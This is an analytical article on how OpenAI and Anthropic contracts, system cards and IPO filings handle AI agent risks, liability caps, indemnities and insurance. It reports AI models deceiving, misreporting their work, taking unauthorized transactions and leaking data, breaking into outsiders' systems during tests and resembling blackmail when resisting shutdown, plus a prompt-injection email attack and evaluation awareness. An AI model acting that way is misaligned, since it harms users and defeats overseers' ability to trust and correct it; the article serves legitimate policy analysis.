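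OpenAI is more candid in its Elevated Risk labels of February 2026. On the help page for the labels, it acknowledges that the labelled features carry risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". It adds that some users may be comfortable with those risks and should be able to decide for themselves, especially when they work with private data. For example, a developer can weigh the time saved by letting Codex look up documentation online against the chance that a web page hijacks Codex.

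But the help page gives no rates, so the developer doesn't learn how large that chance is. The phrase "the industry's" also makes the weakness sound as if it belongs to no particular company. That is partly fair, since every provider's agents have it, but OpenAI decides which features to ship before the problem is solved.

OpenAI's March 2026 post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* cites an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked 50% of the time in testing. The attack was an email that looked like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring. The email listed some ordinary tasks and also claimed that the user's AI assistant had full authority to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system".

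The 50% figure describes one attack, which outsiders reported because it worked, and one user request, so it doesn't mean that half of all attacks succeed. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source about a new employee process, which gave ChatGPT a reason to follow the email. OpenAI writes that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. When the model is fooled, a separate check can block the transmission or show the user what is about to be sent. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether that check was running when the attack worked half the time.

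OpenAI concludes in the post that filtering can't catch every attack, so agents need limits that contain the damage when one succeeds. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who will sometimes fall for a false refund claim, and whose employer therefore caps refunds. An employer usually bears the loss when a swindler fools its staff, but it also chooses and trains them, so the comparison is a weak reason to make the user pay. A user is more like a business that hires a temp through an agency, and would expect the agency to disclose that its temps sometimes follow strangers' instructions.

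### Dots and the card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Service terms of November 13, 2026 don't mention prompt injection anywhere, including in the section on dots. The closest they come is a warning in capitals not to add an app unless the user knows and trusts it. That might stop someone from connecting a dot to a dubious coupon service, but it doesn't help with an email account, which the user has good reason to trust but which delivers messages from anyone.

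When OpenAI launched dots, it added an appendix about them to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model dots ran on. All six risks appear there in some form.

| Risk | Do the Service terms name it? | Who bears it? | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | Yes, for health and financial tools | The user | Named and measured: fewer errors than the previous model on conversations users had flagged |
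| User misuse | Yes | The user | Named and measured: safeguards on dots blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity |
| Prompt injection | No | Probably the user | Named and measured: no successes in 2,638 automated attempts on dots; 8.5% within 15 attempts on an outside benchmark of the model |
| Unauthorized model action | Not by name, but they cover "actions they take" | The user | Named and measured: 3.0% unintended outcomes in simulated workplaces |
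| False reports about its work | No | Not addressed | Named and measured: 2.5% to 3.3% failed to mention a missing search tool |
| Loss of data or money | Yes, for payment errors and for data in beta services | The user | Named and measured: 4.3% unauthorized transactions, 4.5% data leaks |

The figures on transactions and data leaks come from tests in simulated email, messaging, sales and project software. OpenAI designed the tasks to make mistakes likely, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused files and complicated permissions, but left a safe way to finish each one. It ran the tests with and without a "confirmation policy", which users get by default and which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval.

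| Outcome in tests | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with it | GPT-6 Astra without it | GPT-6 Astra with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

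Approval requests prevented about four-fifths of the unauthorized transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, but only about a third of Astra's, which were already much rarer. They had no measurable effect on Astra's data leaks. A model requests approval only for actions it identifies as needing it, so it won't request approval if it doesn't detect that it is sharing the wrong file.

These rates are weak evidence about everyday use, because most errands aren't set up as traps. But they show that OpenAI measured unauthorized transactions separately before it made users responsible for "transactions made on your behalf". The contract doesn't distinguish a purchase the user wanted from one that would count as a failure in the system card.

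The appendix reports better results for dots themselves. OpenAI gave each of 100 simulated dots 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks written by an automated attacker. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, the attacker used the dot's responses to refine a single email. All 2,638 attempts, made across 100 separate chains of refinement, failed.

Finding no successful attacks doesn't show that the risk is zero. If attacks worked on 3% of inboxes like these, a test of 100 inboxes would still find no successes about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100), so the first test can't confidently rule out a rate just under 3% per inbox. For the second test, the limit would be about 0.1% per attempt if all 2,638 attempts were independent, but attempts in the same chain resemble one another. OpenAI had also used the same family of automated attackers to train Astra, so Astra may resist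 them better than it would resist unfamiliar ones.

The outside benchmark is probably more informative for that reason. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks against a version of Astra with its safeguards on. An attacker given 15 attempts per scenario succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and sought approval. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested some of the scenarios. It launched dots while still working on what it calls "known vulnerabilities", and said that attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. OpenAI publicly acknowledged these weaknesses at about the same time as it published a contract that doesn't mention them.

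Some of the users' contractual duties nevertheless match the findings. If attacks tend to need permissive instructions, then setting "appropriate limits" makes a dot safer. In another test, the scope of a task or the dot's permissions changed partway through. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change in permission was explicit, so telling a dot plainly that it may no longer do something seems to work.

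It is harder to keep giving clear instructions over time. OpenAI also gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without the user saying so. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, the rate was 19.7%. None of the violations was severe, and OpenAI thinks a reasonable user might not strongly object to some of them. But an always-on agent could complete ten tasks in a morning, and a user can't easily restate the limits for each one.

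Of the six risks, false reports pose the most difficulty for the contract because they make the user's duty to review less effective. If a dot wrongly reports that it paid a bill, a user who reads the report carefully will still miss the mistake. The closest test gave models a task that normally requires a search, but no working search tool. Astra failed to disclose that it couldn't search in 2.5% to 3.3% of runs under the time settings designed to resemble dots, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so in 77.8% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. On coding tasks chosen to induce models to misrepresent their work, GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as Astra.

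OpenAI doesn't rely on users alone to catch such failures. It runs a monitor for misaligned behavior whenever customers' copies of Astra use tools, at what it describes as "significant compute cost". Like the read-only mode for background research, the monitor is better evidence of what OpenAI expects than section 14 is. (OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.)

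The contract and the card did not cover the same dots for long. On November 3, five weeks after the launch, Sood (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that dots would start choosing among several models, including GPT-6.1 Terra. The contract needed no change because it applies to a dot whatever model runs it, but the appendix covers dots running on GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-6 Sol as a comparison in one test.

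### The model OpenAI held back

One set of test results did change what users got. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

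TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) noted that OpenAI unveiled Dots less than a day later, running on the older GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had used GPT-6.1 Astra instead, users would have been responsible for a model that strayed more often, with no notice of this in the terms.

OpenAI reportedly shelved a finished model over concerns about deception and unauthorized actions. That is expensive, particularly for a company racing Meta, so it shows that OpenAI takes both risks seriously. Yet its Service terms don't mention deception by a model, and they cover unauthorized actions only by making users responsible for everything a dot does, so someone reading only the terms would have missed both concerns. In November, OpenAI released a later model, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects.

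### Anthropic's policy and the Fable models

Anthropic's usage policy names prompt injection in two places, both as an attack users might make and as a risk to them. The rules against platform abuse forbid users to get around Claude's restrictions by telling it to produce harmful output, and give "jailbreaking or prompt injection" as examples. The rules on physical equipment describe prompt injection as a hazard that users should consider before they connect Claude to a machine.

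OpenAI's card distinguishes "direct" attacks, which come from the user, from "indirect" ones, which come from outside content. Anthropic's policy doesn't mention indirect attacks on ordinary software agents, such as those that read email, although far more people use email than robot arms.

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026, three days before the policy took effect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, whose chapter on agent safety includes sections on malicious influence campaigns and prompt injection.

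The rates in the table come from the June 2026 system card for Fable 5, as summarized by the agency Digital Applied (2026), and may not hold for Fable 5.2. A dash means the agency's headline figures don't include that risk.

| Risk | Does the policy name it? | Who bears it? | System cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | Yes | In high-risk uses, the qualified reviewer | — |
| User misuse | Yes | The user | Named in the Fable 5.2 card, including influence campaigns |
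| Prompt injection | Yes, as misconduct and as a hazard for equipment | The user must assess it; the policy doesn't assign the loss | Named in the Fable 5.2 card; 0.41% of attacks on coding succeeded (Fable 5) |
| Unauthorized model action | Not by name | The user answers for an agent's compliance | — |
| False reports about its work | No | Not addressed | 4.6% dishonest summaries of code (Fable 5) |
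| Loss of data or money | Not as a loss to the user | Left to the contracts | — |

Fable 5 did much better than earlier Claude models. The attack rate on coding was 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, and the rate of dishonest summaries was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also reported in the card that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

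The results VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, show more clearly how much such numbers depend on the test. In a restricted coding environment, no attack worked in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical screen with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

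Those last figures also show that some situations are much more dangerous than others. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt and approach certainty long before the 200th. Nearly every attempt must therefore have failed in some scenarios, while attackers succeeded quickly in others. A user whose work resembles the more vulnerable scenarios faces far more risk than the average, and she couldn't learn from a single sentence in a contract whether hers does.

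Anthropic's worst findings about unauthorized actions came from outside its system cards. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking skills in 2026, the model took actions beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and those actions affected real people and organizations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that ordinary Fable users get were off.

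The company had already reported four cases in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, which was false because someone had set up the tests wrongly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, a rate of roughly one in 47,000. The institute's rate was about one in five. The tests, the models and the definitions of a failure all differed, so neither number is a general rate at which Claude exceeds its instructions.

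Anthropic investigated these cases as questions about its models' alignment, which seems right. If a customer's agent behaved as these models did, the customer would be violating the usage policy, read strictly, even if she had told the agent to stay inside the exercise.

Test results may also not carry over to ordinary use, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavior audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how this changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

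In one check of this kind, OpenAI replayed about 50,000 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol and found 36% fewer serious problems than with GPT-5.6 Sol. After it removed every task in which a model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, the reduction was 37%. This suggests that those tasks didn't skew the comparison much, but the check can't detect a model that suspects a test without mentioning it.

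### Why the contracts leave out the cause

The simplest explanation for the gap is that these contracts assign responsibility for a loss regardless of its cause. Once a user is responsible for the "actions they take", OpenAI doesn't need to list prompt injection, misread dates or confused files. A list could even hurt the company, because a lawyer could argue that OpenAI was responsible for any cause it left out.

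But some parts of OpenAI's Service terms do take causes into account. OpenAI promises to cover some copyright claims against business customers, with six exceptions, including cases where the customer ignored or disabled its safety features. The cause of a claim matters here because OpenAI might have to pay. OpenAI also names particular weaknesses in the terms, at least in fields where regulators take an interest. It warns that financial output may be "inaccurate, delayed, or outdated", and tells customers not to use its healthcare product to analyze medical images.

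That leaves some room for the other explanation, that providers avoid admitting a defect in a contract. The simplest version is unconvincing, because OpenAI has said publicly that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. A claimant's lawyer can quote that statement, or the "known vulnerabilities" in the system card, as easily as a line in the terms. A warning in the contract might even help OpenAI, because a user who had accepted it would find it hard to claim that she didn't know about the risk. Anthropic already makes a broad admission of this kind when it tells consumers that Actions may not operate as they intended.

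A milder version is more plausible: OpenAI could have put its warnings in help pages and system cards to avoid discussing liability with customers. Business customers negotiate contracts but not those documents, and a lawyer who saw prompt injection mentioned in a contract would ask who pays for the damage. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI had this motive, and the people who write system cards probably don't write the contracts.

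The first explanation accounts for more of the pattern, including Anthropic's policy. That policy mentions prompt injection where it requires users to refrain from it or to guard a machine against it, but not in the sentence that only makes users responsible for their agents.

The main exception is OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels, where OpenAI names prompt injection in text that also affects what it owes customers. Consumers lose little when a labelled feature is excluded from the standard warranties, because their contract already disclaims most promises, but business customers lose the promise that the service will match its documentation. OpenAI says it may remove a label once it judges the risks "reasonably mitigated". If the feature then moved to the standard terms, OpenAI would be making that promise about it for the first time, which would be better evidence of OpenAI's confidence in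 the feature than another good test result.

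## What providers will pay for, and what courts and investors are told

OpenAI and Anthropic promise to pay for certain copyright claims against business customers. Their standard terms offer almost nothing for an agent's mistakes, though a provider that trusts its agents might offer to pay for their failures.

### A $5,000 mistake

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare flights, and it instead buys $5,000 of tickets that the airline won't refund. She has paid the provider $20 a month for more than a year.

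Anthropic's consumer contract limits the company's total liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. The terms of X, which offers Grok, set the same limit. Google's consumer terms, which cover Gemini, set the limit at $200 or 12 months' fees, according to Loyal Agents, a project that classifies what providers' terms imply about agents. Anthropic's business contract sets it at 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas.

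| Terms | Limit | Most the provider would owe | Left with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | $100 or six months' payments | $120 | $4,880 |
| X | $100 or six months' payments | $120 | $4,880 |
| OpenAI, consumer | 12 months' payments | $240 | $4,760 |
| Google, consumer | $200 or 12 months' fees | $240 | $4,760 |
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | $240 | $4,760 |

If courts enforced these caps, the user would bear 95% to 98% of the loss. She might well bear all of it, because Anthropic's consumer contract, just before the cap, excludes liability for all damages, including direct ones. The $120 matters only if a court rejects that exclusion and keeps the cap. The business contract excludes lost profits and lost data, so a company whose agent deleted its customer database might recover less than $240, or nothing. The user would probably recover more through her bank,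 and OpenAI's clause on dots directs users who find an error to theirs.

The caps depend on price and have no obvious connection to risk. A subscriber who pays Anthropic $200 a month has a cap of $1,200, although her agent may be no more likely to buy the wrong tickets than one on a cheaper plan. Google's limit appears in its general terms, dated May 2024, and X was already using its formula when it was called Twitter and had no chatbot, so neither company can have based its figure on an estimate of what agents would cost.

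Anthropic tells consumers that it "would not offer the services" on these terms without the limits. A lawyer probably added this because courts are more willing to enforce a limit that is clearly part of the bargain, though it could also be read as an admission that the service is too risky to stand behind.

If one subscriber in 10,000 had a $5,000 loss like the one on the tickets each month, covering the losses in full would cost the provider 50 cents per subscriber. At one in 250, it would cost $20, the whole subscription. A provider could therefore believe that its agent was right for 99.6% of subscribers every month and still be unable to afford to cover the losses. It would also have to deal with people who regretted a purchase and blamed the agent. So a provider that refuses to pay may still be quite confident in its agent.

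### OpenAI's copyright indemnity

OpenAI does make one substantial promise to pay, in the Service terms for its business customers. A customer that wants OpenAI to cover a claim over ChatGPT's output has to get through these steps:

1. The customer must use the API or one of the plans that OpenAI groups as "Enterprise", which include those for universities and healthcare. The clause doesn't name the separate ChatGPT Business plan.
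2. Someone else must bring a claim. The customer's own losses don't count.
3. The claim must be that using or distributing the output infringes an intellectual property right, such as a copyright.
4. The output must not come from a beta service or from Prompt-to-Voice, the tool that makes synthetic voices from written descriptions.
5. None of six exceptions may apply.

The exceptions remove the indemnity if the customer:

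- knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to infringe;
- disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant citation, filtering or safety features;
- modified the output or combined it with products that OpenAI didn't provide;
- had no right to use the input or the files used to fine-tune the model;
- faces a trademark claim over its use of the output in trade;
- used output containing content from a third party's product.

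Suppose a hotel chain on an Enterprise plan publishes a ChatGPT-written brochure, and a travel writer sues because two paragraphs match her book. If the chain printed the text unchanged, with the filters on, OpenAI should cover the claim. If an employee rewrote the opening and put the text into another company's design software, the third exception could apply. OpenAI presumably means to exclude infringement that the changes caused, but the clause isn't limited to that and, read literally, excludes most of the ways a business uses text.

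That exception is worse for agents, since most of their work passes through other companies' software. If an agent takes a photograph from a connected app and puts it on the customer's website, the last exception would probably apply as well. The indemnity probably doesn't cover features with an Elevated Risk label either, since OpenAI seems to treat them as beta services.

Even so, this is a real promise, and Anthropic makes a similar one. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's 12-month cap doesn't apply to its indemnities. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company disclosed "uncapped indemnities" to investors. It also mentions a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for. The settlement concerned pirated books that Anthropic had acquired, not text that its customers published,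 so it is a poor guide to what the indemnity will cost. But it makes it hard to call copyright a cheap risk, the kind that the risk-transfer account predicts providers will cover.

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced copyright protection for business customers between September and December 2023. Competition probably explains these promises better than confidence in the models' outputs, since four companies are unlikely to have become confident in the same four months. More likely, corporate lawyers were asking for protection and no provider wanted to be the only one without it.

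### Insurance for what agents do

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in its standard terms to cover a customer's losses from an agent's unauthorized action. The closest is the copyright indemnity, which would cover some claims over what an agent publishes. Under OpenAI's business agreement, OpenAI and the customer are "not legal partners or agents", which Loyal Agents classifies as an express disclaimer. Such clauses are common in contracts between companies, but this one would help OpenAI argue that it doesn't owe the duties of loyalty and care that a human agent owes a client.

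Large customers may have negotiated better terms. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. Outsiders rarely see negotiated contracts, so they can't tell whether any provider has agreed to cover an agent's mistakes.

A business could buy insurance instead, but its ordinary policy may no longer cover claims involving generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for these claims in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Some firms sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla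 began offering policies, backed by Lloyd's underwriters, for losses when an AI tool fails to work as intended. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard. These products are all for businesses, and a person with a $20 subscription can't realistically buy one.

Insurers are cautious partly because many customers use the same model. In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each of which loses $1,000 to agent mistakes in an average year. If the mistakes are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million every year and can plan for it. If they all come from one flaw that appears once in ten years and costs each firm $10,000, the average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer has to pay $100 million at once.

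In its securities filing, Anthropic applied this reasoning to much larger losses. It said that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought insurers might also lack the expertise. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* quotes the company as saying that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". If insurers can't cover a loss and the contracts exclude it, the people harmed will bear most of it, however much a court awards them.

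### The terms in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August, alleging among other things that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI had failed to warn of its dangers.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death and pointed to its terms. These required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards, and stated that users accepted that they used it at their own risk. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the product as it was designed to work. At the end of 2025 the case was awaiting trial, and no court had decided whether the terms defeated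 any of the claims.

One of the two ways OpenAI used the terms was to make a contract argument from the "own risk" clause, which works only if the contract is valid. In California, minors can cancel most contracts they make, and a canceled contract can't limit what OpenAI owes. The parents also have their own claim over their son's death, though an agreement he made could still affect it.

The rule against self-harm supports a different argument, that misuse caused the death. This argument depends less on the contract, because a jury could find that someone misused a product even if he never signed anything. But in a product liability case, a manufacturer is generally expected to plan for misuse it can foresee. The family's lawyer can use the rule as good evidence that OpenAI foresaw people using ChatGPT for self-harm.

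On October 13, 2026, a parent challenged the terms directly in a proposed class action alleging that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026). The two children in the case are 12 and 16. The complaint alleges that a child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". The case is about data, not injury, and OpenAI hadn't responded when Bot Mutiny reported it. But a ruling that the terms don't bind minors would weaken the contract defense in cases like the Raines'.

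The next day, eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The liability cap in ChatGPT's terms is little use against these suits, because a state enforcing its own consumer law hasn't agreed to those terms.

### Two laws that limit the terms

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. A contract can't exclude or limit that liability towards the injured person, so Anthropic's $100 cap would have no effect on claims under the directive.

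However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. If a defect made an agent delete a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them. The user with $5,000 of unwanted tickets would have no claim under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. A company whose database the agent deleted would have no claim either, because only individuals can claim.

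The claimant must also show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A defect would be fairly easy to show in an agent that asked for permission and then ignored the answer, but much harder to show in one that followed an ambiguous instruction foolishly.

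The December 9 date will also cause disputes. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both came out in November 2026, so they probably fall under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software. A provider that substantially modifies an older system after December 9 may bring it under the new rules. When providers update a product every few weeks, somebody will have to decide which updates are substantial.

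Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a lawsuit over harm from that system by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defenses remain, including that the harm was unforeseeable or that the plaintiff was partly to blame.

AB 316 applies to users as well as providers. If a landlord's AI agent sends a tenant a false eviction notice, neither the landlord nor the agent's provider can argue in defense that the agent acted on its own. The law doesn't determine how they should divide the cost, and it doesn't cancel liability caps. Their contract may therefore matter more, since the provider can use it to pass the loss on to the landlord.

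Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has taken a similar view. He rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" on their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or on the users who instruct the agents, but he asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for an unforeseen result. AB 316 leaves that question to the courts, but the providers' contracts make the user responsible.

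### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on October 26, 2026. The filing, a registration statement called a Form S-1, must include a section on the risks of buying the stock. The table compares that section with Anthropic's consumer contract. The entries on agents and caps come from Free Press Journal, which was relaying a Reuters report. That report appeared on September 30, before the public filing, so Anthropic may have changed the wording since.

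| Subject | To consumers, in the contract | To investors, in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by agents | Actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended" | Agents may delete data or make payments that are difficult to reverse |
| Liability caps | Anthropic owes at most $100 or six months' payments | The caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" |
| Control of the models | The technology is "still improving in accuracy, reliability and safety" | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives |
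| Worst case | Not mentioned | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

Investors got a much better description. Anthropic also told them that its agents can sometimes run for days at a time, that more autonomy makes errors more serious, and that the law on agents is unsettled. It is unclear, for example, whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, or when they bind the person who deployed it. All of this would also be useful to a subscriber who connects Claude to her bank account.

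*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing also discloses past events, including the four incidents in which Anthropic's models got into outsiders' systems during security tests. In one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail, including when resisting a shutdown.

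### Why the filing is more candid

Under US securities law, a company that sells shares to the public must disclose the main factors that make the investment risky. If its registration statement leaves out an important fact, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses, even if the company took care. Suppose Anthropic sold 100 million shares at $50 (invented figures), and the price fell to $35 after an agent caused a disaster that the prospectus hadn't mentioned. The buyers could claim up to $1.5 billion, so lawyers include a warning, which takes only a paragraph to write.

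The contract doesn't expose Anthropic to comparable liability for leaving out a risk. It already makes users responsible for Actions whatever the cause, so naming the causes would gain Anthropic little. In both documents the lawyers are trying to reduce what Anthropic might have to pay, and the law favors long warnings to investors and broad exclusions in user contracts. This explains the difference between the documents without assuming that Anthropic is honest with investors and evasive with users.

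Describing something as a possibility when it has already occurred can also expose a company to lawsuits under securities law. In 2021, the federal appeals court for California let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, partly because the company had presented security problems as hypothetical after finding a real one. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to disclose the four incidents instead of writing only that a model "could" gain unauthorized access. This makes the passages about past events better evidence than the warnings around them.

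The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that warning of existential risk used to have few consequences for Anthropic and was even good marketing, whereas a risk factor is a legal representation for which the company can be held liable. That is broadly right, though the strictest liability begins only when the registration takes effect, which it hadn't by October 27. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic states that the information is incomplete and may change, and that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy.

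The site also points out that plaintiffs can use what a company admits to investors in its filings. The user with the $5,000 tickets could quote Anthropic's warning about agents and payments to show that the company knew of the danger. She could also quote its doubts about its caps, though a judge would decide independently whether a cap was enforceable. Because plaintiffs can use the warning this way, it carries a little more legal risk for Anthropic than a speech on the same subject would.

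Risk factors are also limited to what matters to shareholders. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, so one customer's $5,000 loss is irrelevant to shareholders, while a million such losses would total $5 billion. The company even warns that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. That description is fair, but an S-1 isn't meant to inform the public about those risks.

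### Boilerplate for investors

Anthropic's filing lists risk factors on 93 of its 335 pages. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer and is also a listed company, used 38 pages out of more than 250. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic is more worried about AI, or more honest about it.

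Page counts can't support that. Mills's figures put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, at 50,400, though Quantinuum is much less dangerous. Facebook, now Meta, had a section of only 15,600 words when it filed in 2012, which suggests that lawyers have become more thorough. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees these filings, has tried to discourage this by requiring a summary, since 2020, whenever the section runs past 15 pages. Anthropic's is about six times that long.

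Even Anthropic's warning about its own liability caps is partly boilerplate. Cloud software companies have warned for years that the limits in their customer contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate", usually in connection with data breaches. Anthropic, or its lawyers, applied the phrase to agents, much as "Actions" was added to an old list in the consumer contract. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects to lose in court. The description of agents that delete data and move money is less likely to come from a template.

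The sentence about existential risk is unusual. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in an IPO filing, and Nolan notes that the company acknowledges the concern exists "within our organization". A company without that concern would have had little reason to alarm investors, so by the test used for usage policies, this specific clause is some evidence of the risks the company expects.

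Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the same filing played down the danger. He found it largely repetitive boilerplate that mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. The two readings are compatible, because Mills compared Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz compared it with its own public statements. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the filing, Anthropic says advanced systems "could" pose the same danger, which would be true even if the chance were one in a million.

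Numbers would be more useful, and accounting rules may eventually require some. Under US accounting standards, a company must record a loss from a claim once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If enough customers sue Anthropic over what its agents did, it will have to record a figure for those claims in its accounts, even if its contracts still say it owes each of them $100.
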